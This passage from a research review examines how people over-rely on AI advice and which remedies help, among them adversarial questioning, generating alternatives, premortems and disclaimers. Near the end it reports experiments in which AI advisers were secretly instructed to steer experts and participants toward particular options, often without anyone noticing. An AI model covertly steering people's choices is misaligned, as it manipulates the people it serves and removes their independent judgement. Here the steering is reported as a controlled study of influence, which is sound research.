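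| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and everyone expected them to be terrible. Explaining how the Marlins could win did not significantly reduce the fans' belief in the Expos.

This result matters for AI advice because it suggests how considering alternatives could improve people's judgement instead of only making them more suspicious. When the AI is right, the alternatives should often be weak, so considering them should barely change a person's confidence in its answer. When the AI is wrong, there is a better explanation, and finding it should lower that confidence. In Berger and colleagues' terms, the person would have a higher *d′* and not just a higher *c*.

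The experiments do not show that this happens, though. They measured how far a second explanation undid a bias that the researchers had created by asking for the first. They did not involve AI or measure whether people's answers became more accurate. The protection also depends on the alternative seeming plausible, and the correct answer sometimes doesn't. A rare disease or a well-planned deception can seem as unlikely as a title for the Marlins, so explaining it may leave the person as confident in the AI's wrong answer as before.

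### Why asking for ten alternatives can backfire

Listing many alternatives can work less well than listing a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), a study of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. They gave 56 students an account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. The students then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated the chance of that result.

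Students who listed two ways the losing side could have won put its chance of winning at 45%. Students who tried to list ten thought of nearly seven on average, but put the chance at only 24%. A comparison group that wasn't told the outcome gave an average of 55% to whichever side they were asked about.

A second experiment with 79 students added a group that learnt the outcome but listed nothing. This time, everyone estimated the probability they would have given the reported outcome if they had not known it. The average was 58% among those who listed nothing and 68% among those who had to list ten alternatives, so listing ten alternatives increased the bias it was supposed to reduce.

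Sanna and colleagues explain this by how hard the task felt. Someone who struggles to think of a seventh alternative may conclude that there are few good ones. If so, the effect should disappear when people have another explanation for the struggle. Sanna and Schwarz tested this in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003) by asking participants to list four or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

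The second experiment did not establish that a short list helps, although asking for two or three alternatives rather than ten is an obvious lesson to draw. Students who listed two alternatives gave an average of 54%, which did not differ significantly from the 58% of those who listed none. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, later described the short list as significantly reducing hindsight bias, which overstates this result. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

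Difficulty in finding alternatives can be some evidence for the AI's label, as when an analyst who knows military vehicles well can't think of anything else the shapes under the netting could be. But a quota of ten makes the task hard whether or not the label is correct. A novice, who may find it hard to think of even two, could mistake her own ignorance for evidence that the AI is right. The 2003 result suggests warning her that the task is difficult for people who don't know the subject.

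Hirt and colleagues also tested whether practice at finding alternatives carries over to other subjects. Students explained why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their basketball division. Some then named two or eight contenders for a football title, or for the title of best television sitcom, before estimating Portland's chances. Naming two was easy, and it reduced the inflated belief in Portland even when the contenders were sitcoms. But this happened only among people with a low *need for structure*, meaning a weaker preference for order and predictability. People with a higher need for structure may be the most inclined to settle on an AI's first answer.

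### Premortems

A *premortem* applies the idea to future outcomes. Collins's *The premortem* describes the version that the psychologist Gary Klein recommends. A leader describes a plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Team members each write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who afterwards uses the list to improve the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent until then said that the software for an air campaign would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field.

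The analyst could run a premortem on her report by imagining that it is next month and the missile deployment has turned out not to exist. She then has to explain how everyone got it wrong, which leads her back to bridge carriers and decoys. Imagining a failed strike on the missiles would probably make her think of bad weather and missed targets instead, without questioning the label.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Collins points out that the 1989 study behind this figure found about 30% more reasons but did not assess their quality.

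Gallop and Bischoff (2016) later assessed the quality of the risks that teams found. They gave teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is the most encouraging result for premortems, although the teams were examining a plan rather than an AI's conclusion.

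Premortems also lower confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a university lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its disadvantages. After proposing solutions, the students who had imagined failure regained more confidence than any other group, which is good only if the solutions would have worked.

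Lowering people's confidence doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. An analyst who expects to fail because of cloud cover, for example, has no reason to look at the image again. Participants who did premortems were no more likely to take action to improve their results.

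### Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work?

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) combines several of these ideas in one procedure, and intelligence agencies have taught it for years. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted it and similar "structured analytic techniques" because influential insiders endorsed them, not because tests had shown that they worked. A 2004 American law required agencies to use such techniques, and other countries followed.

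Heuer doubted that the method needed testing. When members of an online forum suggested a test in 2010, he replied that common sense was enough to show the value of starting with several hypotheses and looking for evidence inconsistent with them. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't replicate exactly how intelligence agencies use the method.

Mandel and Tetlock's most specific criticism is that the table asks analysts to mark whether evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis without defining the word. One analyst may take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another may take it to mean how likely the hypothesis is, given the evidence. For the netting, the first analyst would write 80% under "decoys" and the second would write 10%. A third may judge how much the evidence resembles what she would expect of decoys, an intuitive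 shortcut of the kind the method is supposed to prevent. Two analysts can therefore reach different conclusions from the same table and evidence, and both will have an official-looking record of their reasoning.

Mandel and Tetlock describe an experiment in which intelligence analysts assigned probabilities to hypotheses. Some had been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it, while others from the same cohort had no ACH training and worked in their own way. The trained analysts were significantly more prone to *unpacking effects*, in which people give a possibility a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately.

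Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that the vehicles are something other than missile launchers. If she is asked about each alternative separately, she might say 30% for bridge carriers, 15% for decoys and 10% for timber lorries. These add up to 55%, although only the way she was asked has changed. ACH may encourage this by giving every hypothesis its own column, though Mandel and Tetlock don't test that explanation.

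Splitting "something else" into more parts can make the AI's answer look less likely without any new evidence, which is a problem for alternative generation in general. Some of the loss of confidence after listing alternatives may therefore be an error toward under-reliance. Mandel and Tetlock cite studies in which strategic intelligence forecasts were already underconfident, so a method that mainly lowers confidence could make such forecasts worse.

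The experiment measured whether analysts' probabilities were consistent with each other on one kind of task. Heuer designed ACH mainly to stop analysts from overlooking explanations, not to produce exact probabilities, so the results don't show that the method is useless. But they also don't support the common view that a structured technique is at least better than nothing. The researchers substantially improved the analysts' accuracy by adjusting each person's finished estimates to make them consistent and then combining the estimates of several people, which didn't require anyone to think differently.

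### Counterfactual explanations from software

Software can also generate alternatives, but the kind that researchers have tested most directly on AI advice shows what would change the AI's output, rather than what else might be true of the world. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) summarises an experiment by Lee and Chew in which seven therapists and ten laypeople judged how well stroke survivors moved. Each participant used an AI with two kinds of explanation. One, *feature importance*, showed how much each measurement, such as the angle of a joint, had contributed to the AI's output. The other, a counterfactual explanation, showed how an abnormal movement would have to change for the AI to classify it as normal.

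Counterfactual explanations reduced participants' over-reliance on wrong AI outputs by 21% compared with feature importance explanations. When the AI was right, participants performed better with either kind of explanation than they did alone, so they were not simply ignoring the AI. When it was wrong, they still performed worse with either kind than they did alone, although therapists' performance fell less than laypeople's.

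The advantage may come from giving people something to check. A therapist can't easily dispute "the joint angle mattered", but can check "this would be normal if she raised her arm higher" by looking at how high the patient raised it. If the arm was high enough, the therapist has found the error. A layperson may not know how high is enough. This account is consistent with the maze experiments, but the study is weak evidence for it because it had only 17 participants.

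Participants nevertheless preferred feature importance. They rated it as more useful, less effortful and more trustworthy, and they were keener to use it.

The person can also produce the counterfactual instead of the AI. Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, tried this with simulated flights into bad weather. The 44 participants, students and university employees rather than pilots, had to choose whether to stay on course, fly around the storm on either side or climb over it. A system called Cognitive Shadow learnt each participant's pattern of choices to alert them when they departed from it.

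After 130 ordinary decisions, participants made 20 more. In each, they chose the best option and the second best, then changed one factor until they preferred the second. Someone who had flown to the left of the storm, for example, might reduce the fuel needed for the route to the right. The researchers hoped these edited cases would show the system the point at which each person switched from one option to the other.

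On average, the edited cases did not improve the system's predictions. In a final set of 20 decisions, it predicted 59% of people's first choices when its training included the edited cases and 72% when it did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same people's data, the figures were 64% and 67%, and the difference was no longer significant. The edited cases helped more when the new option stayed close to the person's original choice. Large edits made the predictions worse, and people who made them also rejected more of the system's recommendations.

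The study did not test over-reliance, because the weather problems had no single right answer and the system was designed to imitate the person. Everyone also did the editing exercise, so the results cannot show whether it improved people's own decisions. The exercise could still be useful to the satellite analyst. If she asks what smallest change in the evidence would make her prefer "bridge carriers", she may think of a path to the river and so know where to look next. A large change, such as moving the vehicles to a building site, would not help her with this case.

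### Alternatives from the person or from an AI

A language model can list ten explanations for a satellite image in seconds. A person who struggles to think of alternatives herself may take that difficulty as a sign that the AI's label must be right, and a ready-made list spares her the struggle. If people over-rely on AI because checking its advice takes effort, the list should also make her more willing to compare explanations, because producing them is much of the work.

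There is little evidence on whether people need to generate the alternatives themselves. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Derek Koehler in which people who generated their own hypotheses considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who judged a set they were given. In Hirt and Markman's own baseball study, however, fans who chose the second team themselves gave almost the same estimate as those who had to explain a Cardinals win. The fans who chose had just read about every team in the division, so they only had to pick a rival from those teams, whereas an analyst has no such list of everything that might be under the netting.

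A list of alternatives supplied by the AI may therefore be most harmful when it looks complete. If the AI suggests bridge carriers, fuel tankers and decoys, the analyst will probably spend her time comparing those three, and a colleague's idea that the vehicles belong to a film crew may never come up. The list is also likely to omit the possibilities the AI missed in its original answer. A model that mislabelled the image because its training data lacked a certain kind of bridge carrier is unlikely to suggest that kind as an alternative.

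AI-written alternatives could also make it harder for people to recognise when an alternative is poor. The baseball fans had to build the case for the Marlins themselves, and their belief in the Expos presumably survived because that case was so weak. A language model can write a fluent case for almost anything. If it makes a poor alternative sound reasonable, the analyst may abandon a correct label, and a list of ten such alternatives could make her doubt it further through unpacking.

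The analyst can get some of both benefits by writing down two or three explanations before she sees the AI's list, much as in a judge-first procedure. The AI can then add to her list without having limited what she thought of herself. None of these experiments tested that order. Tian and colleagues' house-price software presented a case for a different answer after people had given their own, but only at the end of a series of questions, so the separate effect of that case is unknown. Whoever suggests the explanations, the analyst still has to check them against the facts, such as whether there is a path to the river.

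## Experiments that compare the interventions directly

Most experiments compare one kind of remedy with no remedy. If adversarial questioning does well in one experiment and alternative scenarios do badly in another, the reason may be that one task was easier or one AI was wrong more often. A fair comparison gives similar people the same cases and the same AI, so that only the remedy differs. Few experiments compare two or more kinds of remedy this way. In the one with the clearest result, on intelligence analysis, adversarial questioning worked best.

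### Three remedies in intelligence analysis

For a 2026 dissertation on AI in military cyber operations and intelligence, Laszlo Pokorny ran an experiment with 156 participants. It compared adversarial questioning, alternative-scenario generation and probabilistic reasoning aids with a control group. The cases came from three disciplines: intercepted signals, imagery and mapping, and public sources. Some cases had more ambiguous evidence than others.

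Adversarial questioning did best. People in that group were 13 percentage points more accurate than the control group, with Cohen's *d* of 1.30. This measure is

*d* = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation,

so the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, must have been about 10 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the questioning group did better than about 90% of the control group.

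Pokorny reports the overall effect of the interventions on accuracy as *F*(3, 144) = 10.94. *F* compares the differences between the groups' averages with the differences one would expect from the variation between individuals. It should be close to 1 if the interventions make no difference, and a value of 10.94 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. It doesn't show which groups differ. The share of variation that the interventions account for, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment, is called partial eta squared:

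3 × 10.94 ÷ (3 × 10.94 + 144) = 0.19.

Questioning helped more when the evidence was highly ambiguous, where Pokorny gives a partial eta squared of 0.33.

We can also infer part of the design from the number 144, which is the number of participants minus the number of separate groups. That makes 156 − 144 = 12 groups, which matches four conditions times three disciplines, so each person probably worked in one discipline and saw both levels of ambiguity. Each group would then have 13 people and each condition 39. With 39 people per condition, the 95% interval for *d* runs from about 0.8 to 1.8, or roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Even 8 points would be a substantial improvement. But Pokorny emphasises the best of three interventions, and the largest of several estimates is usually inflated by chance, so the true benefit is more likely to be below 13 points than above it.

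### How the other two remedies probably did

Pokorny's abstract doesn't give the gains from alternative scenarios or probabilistic aids, but one can estimate them from the other figures. Measure accuracy in standard deviations above the control group, so that the control group is at 0 and the questioning group at 1.30. Let *S* be the sum of the squared distances of the four averages from their common mean. With 39 people in each condition,

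*F* = 39 × *S* ÷ 3,

and an *F* of 10.94 means that *S* is 0.84.

If the other two averages are both halfway, at 0.65, then *S* is 2 × 0.65², or about 0.845. Moving either average away from 0.65 makes *S* larger. Given the reported figures, both averages must therefore be very close to 0.65, which means that both remedies produced gains of about 6 to 7 points, half the gain from questioning.

This reconstruction assumes that the conditions were equal in size and that Pokorny calculated *d* from the variation across the whole experiment. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If Pokorny used only the questioning and control groups, and their scores varied slightly less than everyone else's, the correct *d* might be 1.2 instead of 1.3. The gain from alternative scenarios could then be as small as 2 points or as large as 11.

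If the reconstruction is right, questioning outperformed alternative scenarios by about 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and alternative scenarios outperformed no intervention by the same amount. An intelligence agency that already teaches its analysts to generate alternatives would then have some reason to add questions, but not to think the alternatives were useless.

### What the result leaves open

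Pokorny's abstract doesn't describe the participants or the questions they answered, and it doesn't report how often they followed the AI when it was wrong. The experiment's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that over-reliance fell.

The 13-point gain in overall accuracy suggests that either the AI was wrong often or the questions also helped people when it was right. If the AI was wrong in 20% of cases and the questions helped only in those cases, they would have had to raise accuracy there by 65 points, which is hard to believe. If the AI was wrong in half the cases, 26 points would be enough.

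The experiment had no separate group for cognitive forcing, so it can't show whether a question works better than a pause or a judgement made before seeing the advice. Questions that people must answer are also a kind of forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance, and some of the benefit may have come from the interruption. A fifth group that had to pause for as long as the questions took, without being asked anything, would have helped to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the interruption.

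The rest of the dissertation concerns organisations rather than the choice of intervention. Pokorny examined 30 government oversight documents and found that only two explicitly addressed automation bias. He then simulated 100 scenarios in which biased outputs spread through five kinds of network. The rate at which bias spread had a correlation of 0.60 with escalation, stronger than that of the AI's accuracy. This is a reason to study how analysts pass on each other's mistakes, but it is not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modeller decides how one agent influences the next.

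Pokorny also ran 50 exercises in which one side attacked and the other defended. Analysts and AI together detected 71% of attacks on average, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for the AI alone. If the two had noticed attacks independently, and an alarm from either had counted, they would have detected about 67%. Most of the advantage could therefore come from having two chances to notice an attack. Neither the simulation nor the exercises compared the three remedies.

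### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

A larger randomised experiment found no such clear winner. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans advice from GPT-4o, a language model now well out of date. Each person answered two difficult five-option logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read the advice and answered again. The researchers made right and wrong advice equally common on the logic questions.

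One group saw ordinary advice with reasons. The others saw one of three modified versions:

- *Disclaimer*: a sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information, since the model might not know their full situation.
- *Highlighting*: red and pink marked the words about which the model had been least certain when it produced them.
- *Implicit answer*: the advice argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

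All participants, including the control group, made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The experiment therefore measured what each design adds to that procedure, and a design might have a larger effect on people who see the advice straight away. The experiment compared several ways of making people think, but did not include adversarial questioning or alternative scenarios.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Bo and colleagues also count switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. The last two columns give *d′* and *c*, calculated from the published shares with Berger and colleagues' formulas. A higher *d′* means people were better at telling right advice from wrong, and a higher *c* means they were more reluctant to take any advice.

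| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 66% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 52% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 58% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Over-reliance fell most with highlighting and implicit answers, but people in those groups also followed less of the right advice. This loss was not statistically significant in either group, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Only the disclaimer group followed less of the wrong advice and more of the right advice. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers divided the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed. This ratio was significantly higher with the disclaimer (1.62) than with ordinary advice (1.17; *p* = 0.04).

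It would be surprising if one standard sentence, identical under right and wrong advice, really helped people tell the two apart better than the other designs did. It may have prompted some people to reread the argument. But the researchers tested the ratio 12 times (each of the three designs once on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the jars), and only this test was significant. One significant result in 12 is weak evidence, especially when it comes from two logic questions. None of the designs significantly changed how many of those questions people finally answered correctly.

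Other research on general warnings is also discouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they consider. In one of the studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising and improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. Such descriptions help people decide which advice to check, which a standing disclaimer can't do. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

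Highlighting may have fallen short because it marked the wrong kind of uncertainty. A language model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities while consistently making the same logical mistake. The highlighting then marks a harmless word but not the mistake. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and felt less confident because of it.

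### The jars

For the jars, advice could be wrong and still useful. If someone guessed 300 jellybeans and the AI suggested 600, moving towards the AI's figure would bring her closer to the true number, 856. The researchers measured how far people moved with the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If she settled on 450, the weight would be 0.5. The researchers counted advice as good if following it would have improved the person's estimate. They repeated their analysis with three thresholds for what counts as following the advice.

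When any noticeable move towards the advice counted as following it, the control group followed 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad, so it barely distinguished between the two. When the last step of the calculation was missing, people followed significantly less of the bad advice (57%), but also significantly less of the good (67%). None of the designs significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad at any threshold.

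One would expect this if people try to save effort. Completing the AI's calculation takes work whether its figure is good or bad, and people can't tell from the result which it is. Some evidently decided that the figure was not worth the trouble. Relative to the time spent on their first estimate, people with implicit answers spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did. The disclaimer added hardly any time.

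Even the groups given the modified advice missed much of its potential benefit. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% right after reading the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the advice had it. Across the four groups, people's confidence on the logic questions also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones, so it didn't help them recognize their mistakes.

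The payments may have affected these results. Participants could earn a small bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct final answer. Unsure participants could give two different answers to improve their chance of earning at least one bonus, which would look like reliance on the AI. This should have happened in all the groups, so it is a better explanation for how often people switched answers than for the differences between designs.

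### Questions compared with imagined changes

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Pokorny's comparison, using AI-written plans, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. People who had to identify the AI's assumptions missed fewer planted errors than people who had to imagine a step failing or changing. This agrees with Pokorny's result, since people who look for assumptions are challenging the advice, while people who answer a what-if question are imagining a different outcome. But neither group differed significantly from the control group. The what-if group also didn't have to propose a rival plan, so the experiment was a poor test of alternative-scenario generation.

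The assumptions question seems to have been no harder to answer, and participants rated it as less mentally demanding than the two questions together. It outperformed the what-if question without leading participants to reject more sound work. Of the 12 people who tried both questions and an ordinary review in interviews, six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred neither.

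Ghosh and colleagues' appendix, in which the assumptions question appears to reduce accuracy, contains another sign that its labels are reversed. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking also appear less accurate there. It would be odd, though not impossible, for people who are willing to consider evidence against their views to be worse at finding errors.

In Tian and colleagues' house-price experiment, questions did not reduce over-reliance significantly more than showing people evidence for and against each price band. Questioning may therefore help because of the contrary evidence it brings up. However, neither group saw the AI's prediction, which could also explain the lack of a significant difference.

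Considering the opposite did better in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), which compares three ways of helping people judge how likely their own answers are to be right: asking them to think of the opposite, having them treat the answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on their confidence. This matters for reliance because people who overrate their own answers may reject good advice, and those who underrate them may accept bad advice.

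Thinking of the opposite made people's confidence more appropriate overall and improved their performance, but they liked the experience less. Betting also improved performance and may have reduced overconfidence, but it did not make confidence more appropriate overall. The researchers chose feedback for their next experiment with AI advice because it worked without making the experience worse. Feedback requires cases with known answers, which an analyst studying a new satellite image does not have. The comparison measured confidence and performance, so it does not show which method best stops people from following wrong AI advice.

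### Why one can't rank the effect sizes

Comparing effect sizes across these experiments is not a reliable way to pick the best remedy. Pokorny's *d* of 1.30 would probably rank first, but *d* depends on how widely scores vary, which depends partly on the length of the test.

Suppose people get about 60% of questions right and their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 7 points. In a test of ten questions, luck makes the scores vary much more than ability does, and their standard deviation is about 17 points. An intervention that adds 13 points then has a *d* of 0.76. In a test of 50 questions, luck largely evens out, the standard deviation falls to about 10 points and the same intervention has a *d* of 1.32. The intervention has not become any better. (The figures are invented.)

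Converting all the results to percentage points would solve this problem but not the others. A gain in overall accuracy depends on how often the AI was wrong, whereas a fall in over-reliance is measured only on the cases where it was wrong. The control groups also differed in what they did. Bo and colleagues' control group judged first, and Ghosh and colleagues' wrote feedback, so an intervention had less to add.

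The studies that Blanchard and colleagues review also measure different behaviour, including whether shoppers chose the right car, whether writers copied false statements and whether people changed their political opinions. Nearly all of them measure reliance, but few directly measure whether people doubted the advice or checked it. Two remedies could therefore reduce reliance equally, one by helping people find the errors and the other by making them suspicious of everything.

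The table below therefore lists evidence for and against each kind of remedy without ranking them by size of effect.

| | Cognitive forcing | Adversarial questioning | Alternative-scenario generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the person has to do** | Judge alone, wait or complete another step before accepting the advice | Consider or answer objections to the advice or to her own reasons | Think of other explanations or outcomes and compare them with the evidence |
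| **Best evidence** | Yan: trainee teachers who judged first copied 26% of misleading recommendations, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first | Pokorny: accuracy 13 points higher than in the control group, though over-reliance is unknown | Hirt and Markman: explaining a plausible rival's win removed the inflated belief in a favourite, in a study without AI. Pokorny: a gain of perhaps 6 to 7 points, by reconstruction |
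| **Contrary evidence** | Schlicker and colleagues: judging first did not protect doctors when the AI failed. A study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite: three forcing designs did not reduce bias in 373 people's judgements of psychiatric risk | Tian and colleagues: people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and accuracy did not improve. Ghosh and colleagues: no clear benefit over an ordinary review | Sanna and colleagues: asking for ten alternatives increased hindsight bias. Mandel and Tetlock: analysts trained in a structured method gave less consistent probabilities |
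| **Cost** | Extra time, often on every case, and a system that people may find more complex | More mental effort, and good questions that someone has to write for each kind of case | Knowledge of the subject, time to test each rival, and a risk of losing confidence in a correct answer |

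## What happens when the evidence is ambiguous

In Pokorny's experiment, adversarial questioning helped more when the evidence was highly ambiguous. Evidence is ambiguous when it leaves more than one conclusion defensible, which is different from three other kinds of uncertainty:

- *Difficulty*: a large maze has one way out, which may take a long time to find. Anyone who finds it can show that it is right.
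- *Known odds*: if 30 in 100 patients with a certain scan result have a tumour, a doctor can't tell whether the next patient has one. But 30% is the right estimate of the risk.
- *Missing data*: the logistics officer doesn't know whether the bridge has collapsed, but a driver who crossed it this morning does.

Suppose a farming cooperative wants to know whether its advice service has made members more productive. Harvests per hectare have risen, but harvests per dollar of running costs have not. The evidence is ambiguous because a competent analyst could defend either measure, and the two lead to opposite recommendations.

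Some ambiguous questions still have a true answer. The vehicles under the netting either are missile launchers or are not, even if no one can tell from the photographs, and a researcher who knows the truth can mark people's answers. Pokorny measured accuracy, so his cases must have had true answers. The cooperative's question has no true answer until someone decides what "productive" means, and no one could settle that definition by collecting more data about the same farms.

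The person who asked the question can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents analysed the same medical evidence, presented as being about a vaccine, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". The agents' prior beliefs affected their results when the instructions left them free to choose the analysis. When the instructions specified which effect to estimate, the vaccine results moved closer to those for alcohol and exposure X.

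When the evidence leaves more than one choice open, a reviewer who looks for mistakes may find none. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) revisits a study in which 42 research teams analysed the same data on immigration and reached results that differed with their ideology. AI agents reproduced 72% of that difference. The agents reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of their reports satisfied a majority of the independent experts who reviewed them.

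### Measures that need no right answer

If two measures of productivity are both defensible, an AI that recommends either one hasn't given wrong advice, so a researcher can't calculate over-reliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* that the standard approach assumes there is a right answer. But an organisation that pays for an expert's judgement still has reason to care whether it is getting the AI's judgement instead.

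One substitute is to make the AI's preference arbitrary and see how far decisions move with it. The researcher flips a coin to decide whether the AI will favour option A or option B, and then calculates

lean effect = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B.

The effect is zero if the AI's advice makes no difference and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it. A large effect does not necessarily mean that people made many errors, since someone who considers two good options equal loses little by taking the one the AI recommends. But it does show that the person signing off on the decision contributes less independent judgement than it appears.

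A researcher can also ask whether people's confidence fits the evidence. If half of the defensible analyses favour expanding the advice service and half favour closing it, an analyst who is 95% sure of either recommendation is overconfident. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes a related measure, the *m-value*: the probability that a plausible analysis of the data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. AI agents estimate it by trying many analyses. Of the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, so extreme results were more common than if the teams had picked their analyses at random. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents think of and consider plausible.

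Two further measures are whether people suspend judgement when they should, and whether they can report how the AI influenced them. Asking whether the AI was helpful does not test their awareness of its influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one kind of misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other kind. One option was designed to be best, so the choices were not ambiguous, but steering is presumably no easier to notice when every option is reasonable. An essay in The Transmitter argues that rejecting a bad answer and noticing that one's framing has changed are separate skills, and that expertise does not guarantee the second.

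### Anthropic's trial with professional analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen and colleagues used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

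Each participant analysed invented data about the Greenfields farming cooperative, whose members could choose to join a subsidised advice service. About 40% had done so. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4% and to stop it otherwise, but did not say how to measure productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options:

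| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
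| What to recommend | Expand the service | Stop it |

Each analytical choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese press account.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent was secretly instructed to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the instructions, and none guessed that they existed.

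On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This is equivalent to the lean effect of 72 percentage points. It is as if participants had followed the agent on 72% of the decisions and made the other 28% without regard to it, matching its lean half the time by chance.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent gave its view on 77% of the decisions before the participant had taken a side. On 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

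The switching is discouraging for judge-first procedures. Analysts who had already stated a preference gave it up more often than not, although there was nothing wrong with it. When the agent opposed their preference, they chose its option less often than the 86% average, but this may be because people who speak up early know or care more about the decision. The trial did not test a judge-first procedure directly, because nobody had to record a judgement before talking to the agent.

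The agent's lean on the last decision, whether to expand or stop the service, had a smaller and uncertain effect of 17 points (*p* = 0.069); the true figure could be zero or about 35. But the agent could influence the recommendation without arguing for it. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analyst's choices of measure, method, farms and weights determine whether the estimate is above or below the threshold, and the recommendation mostly follows from that. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would therefore be too late to influence those choices.

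### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had always chosen the option the agent leaned toward were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, according to KIberblick.

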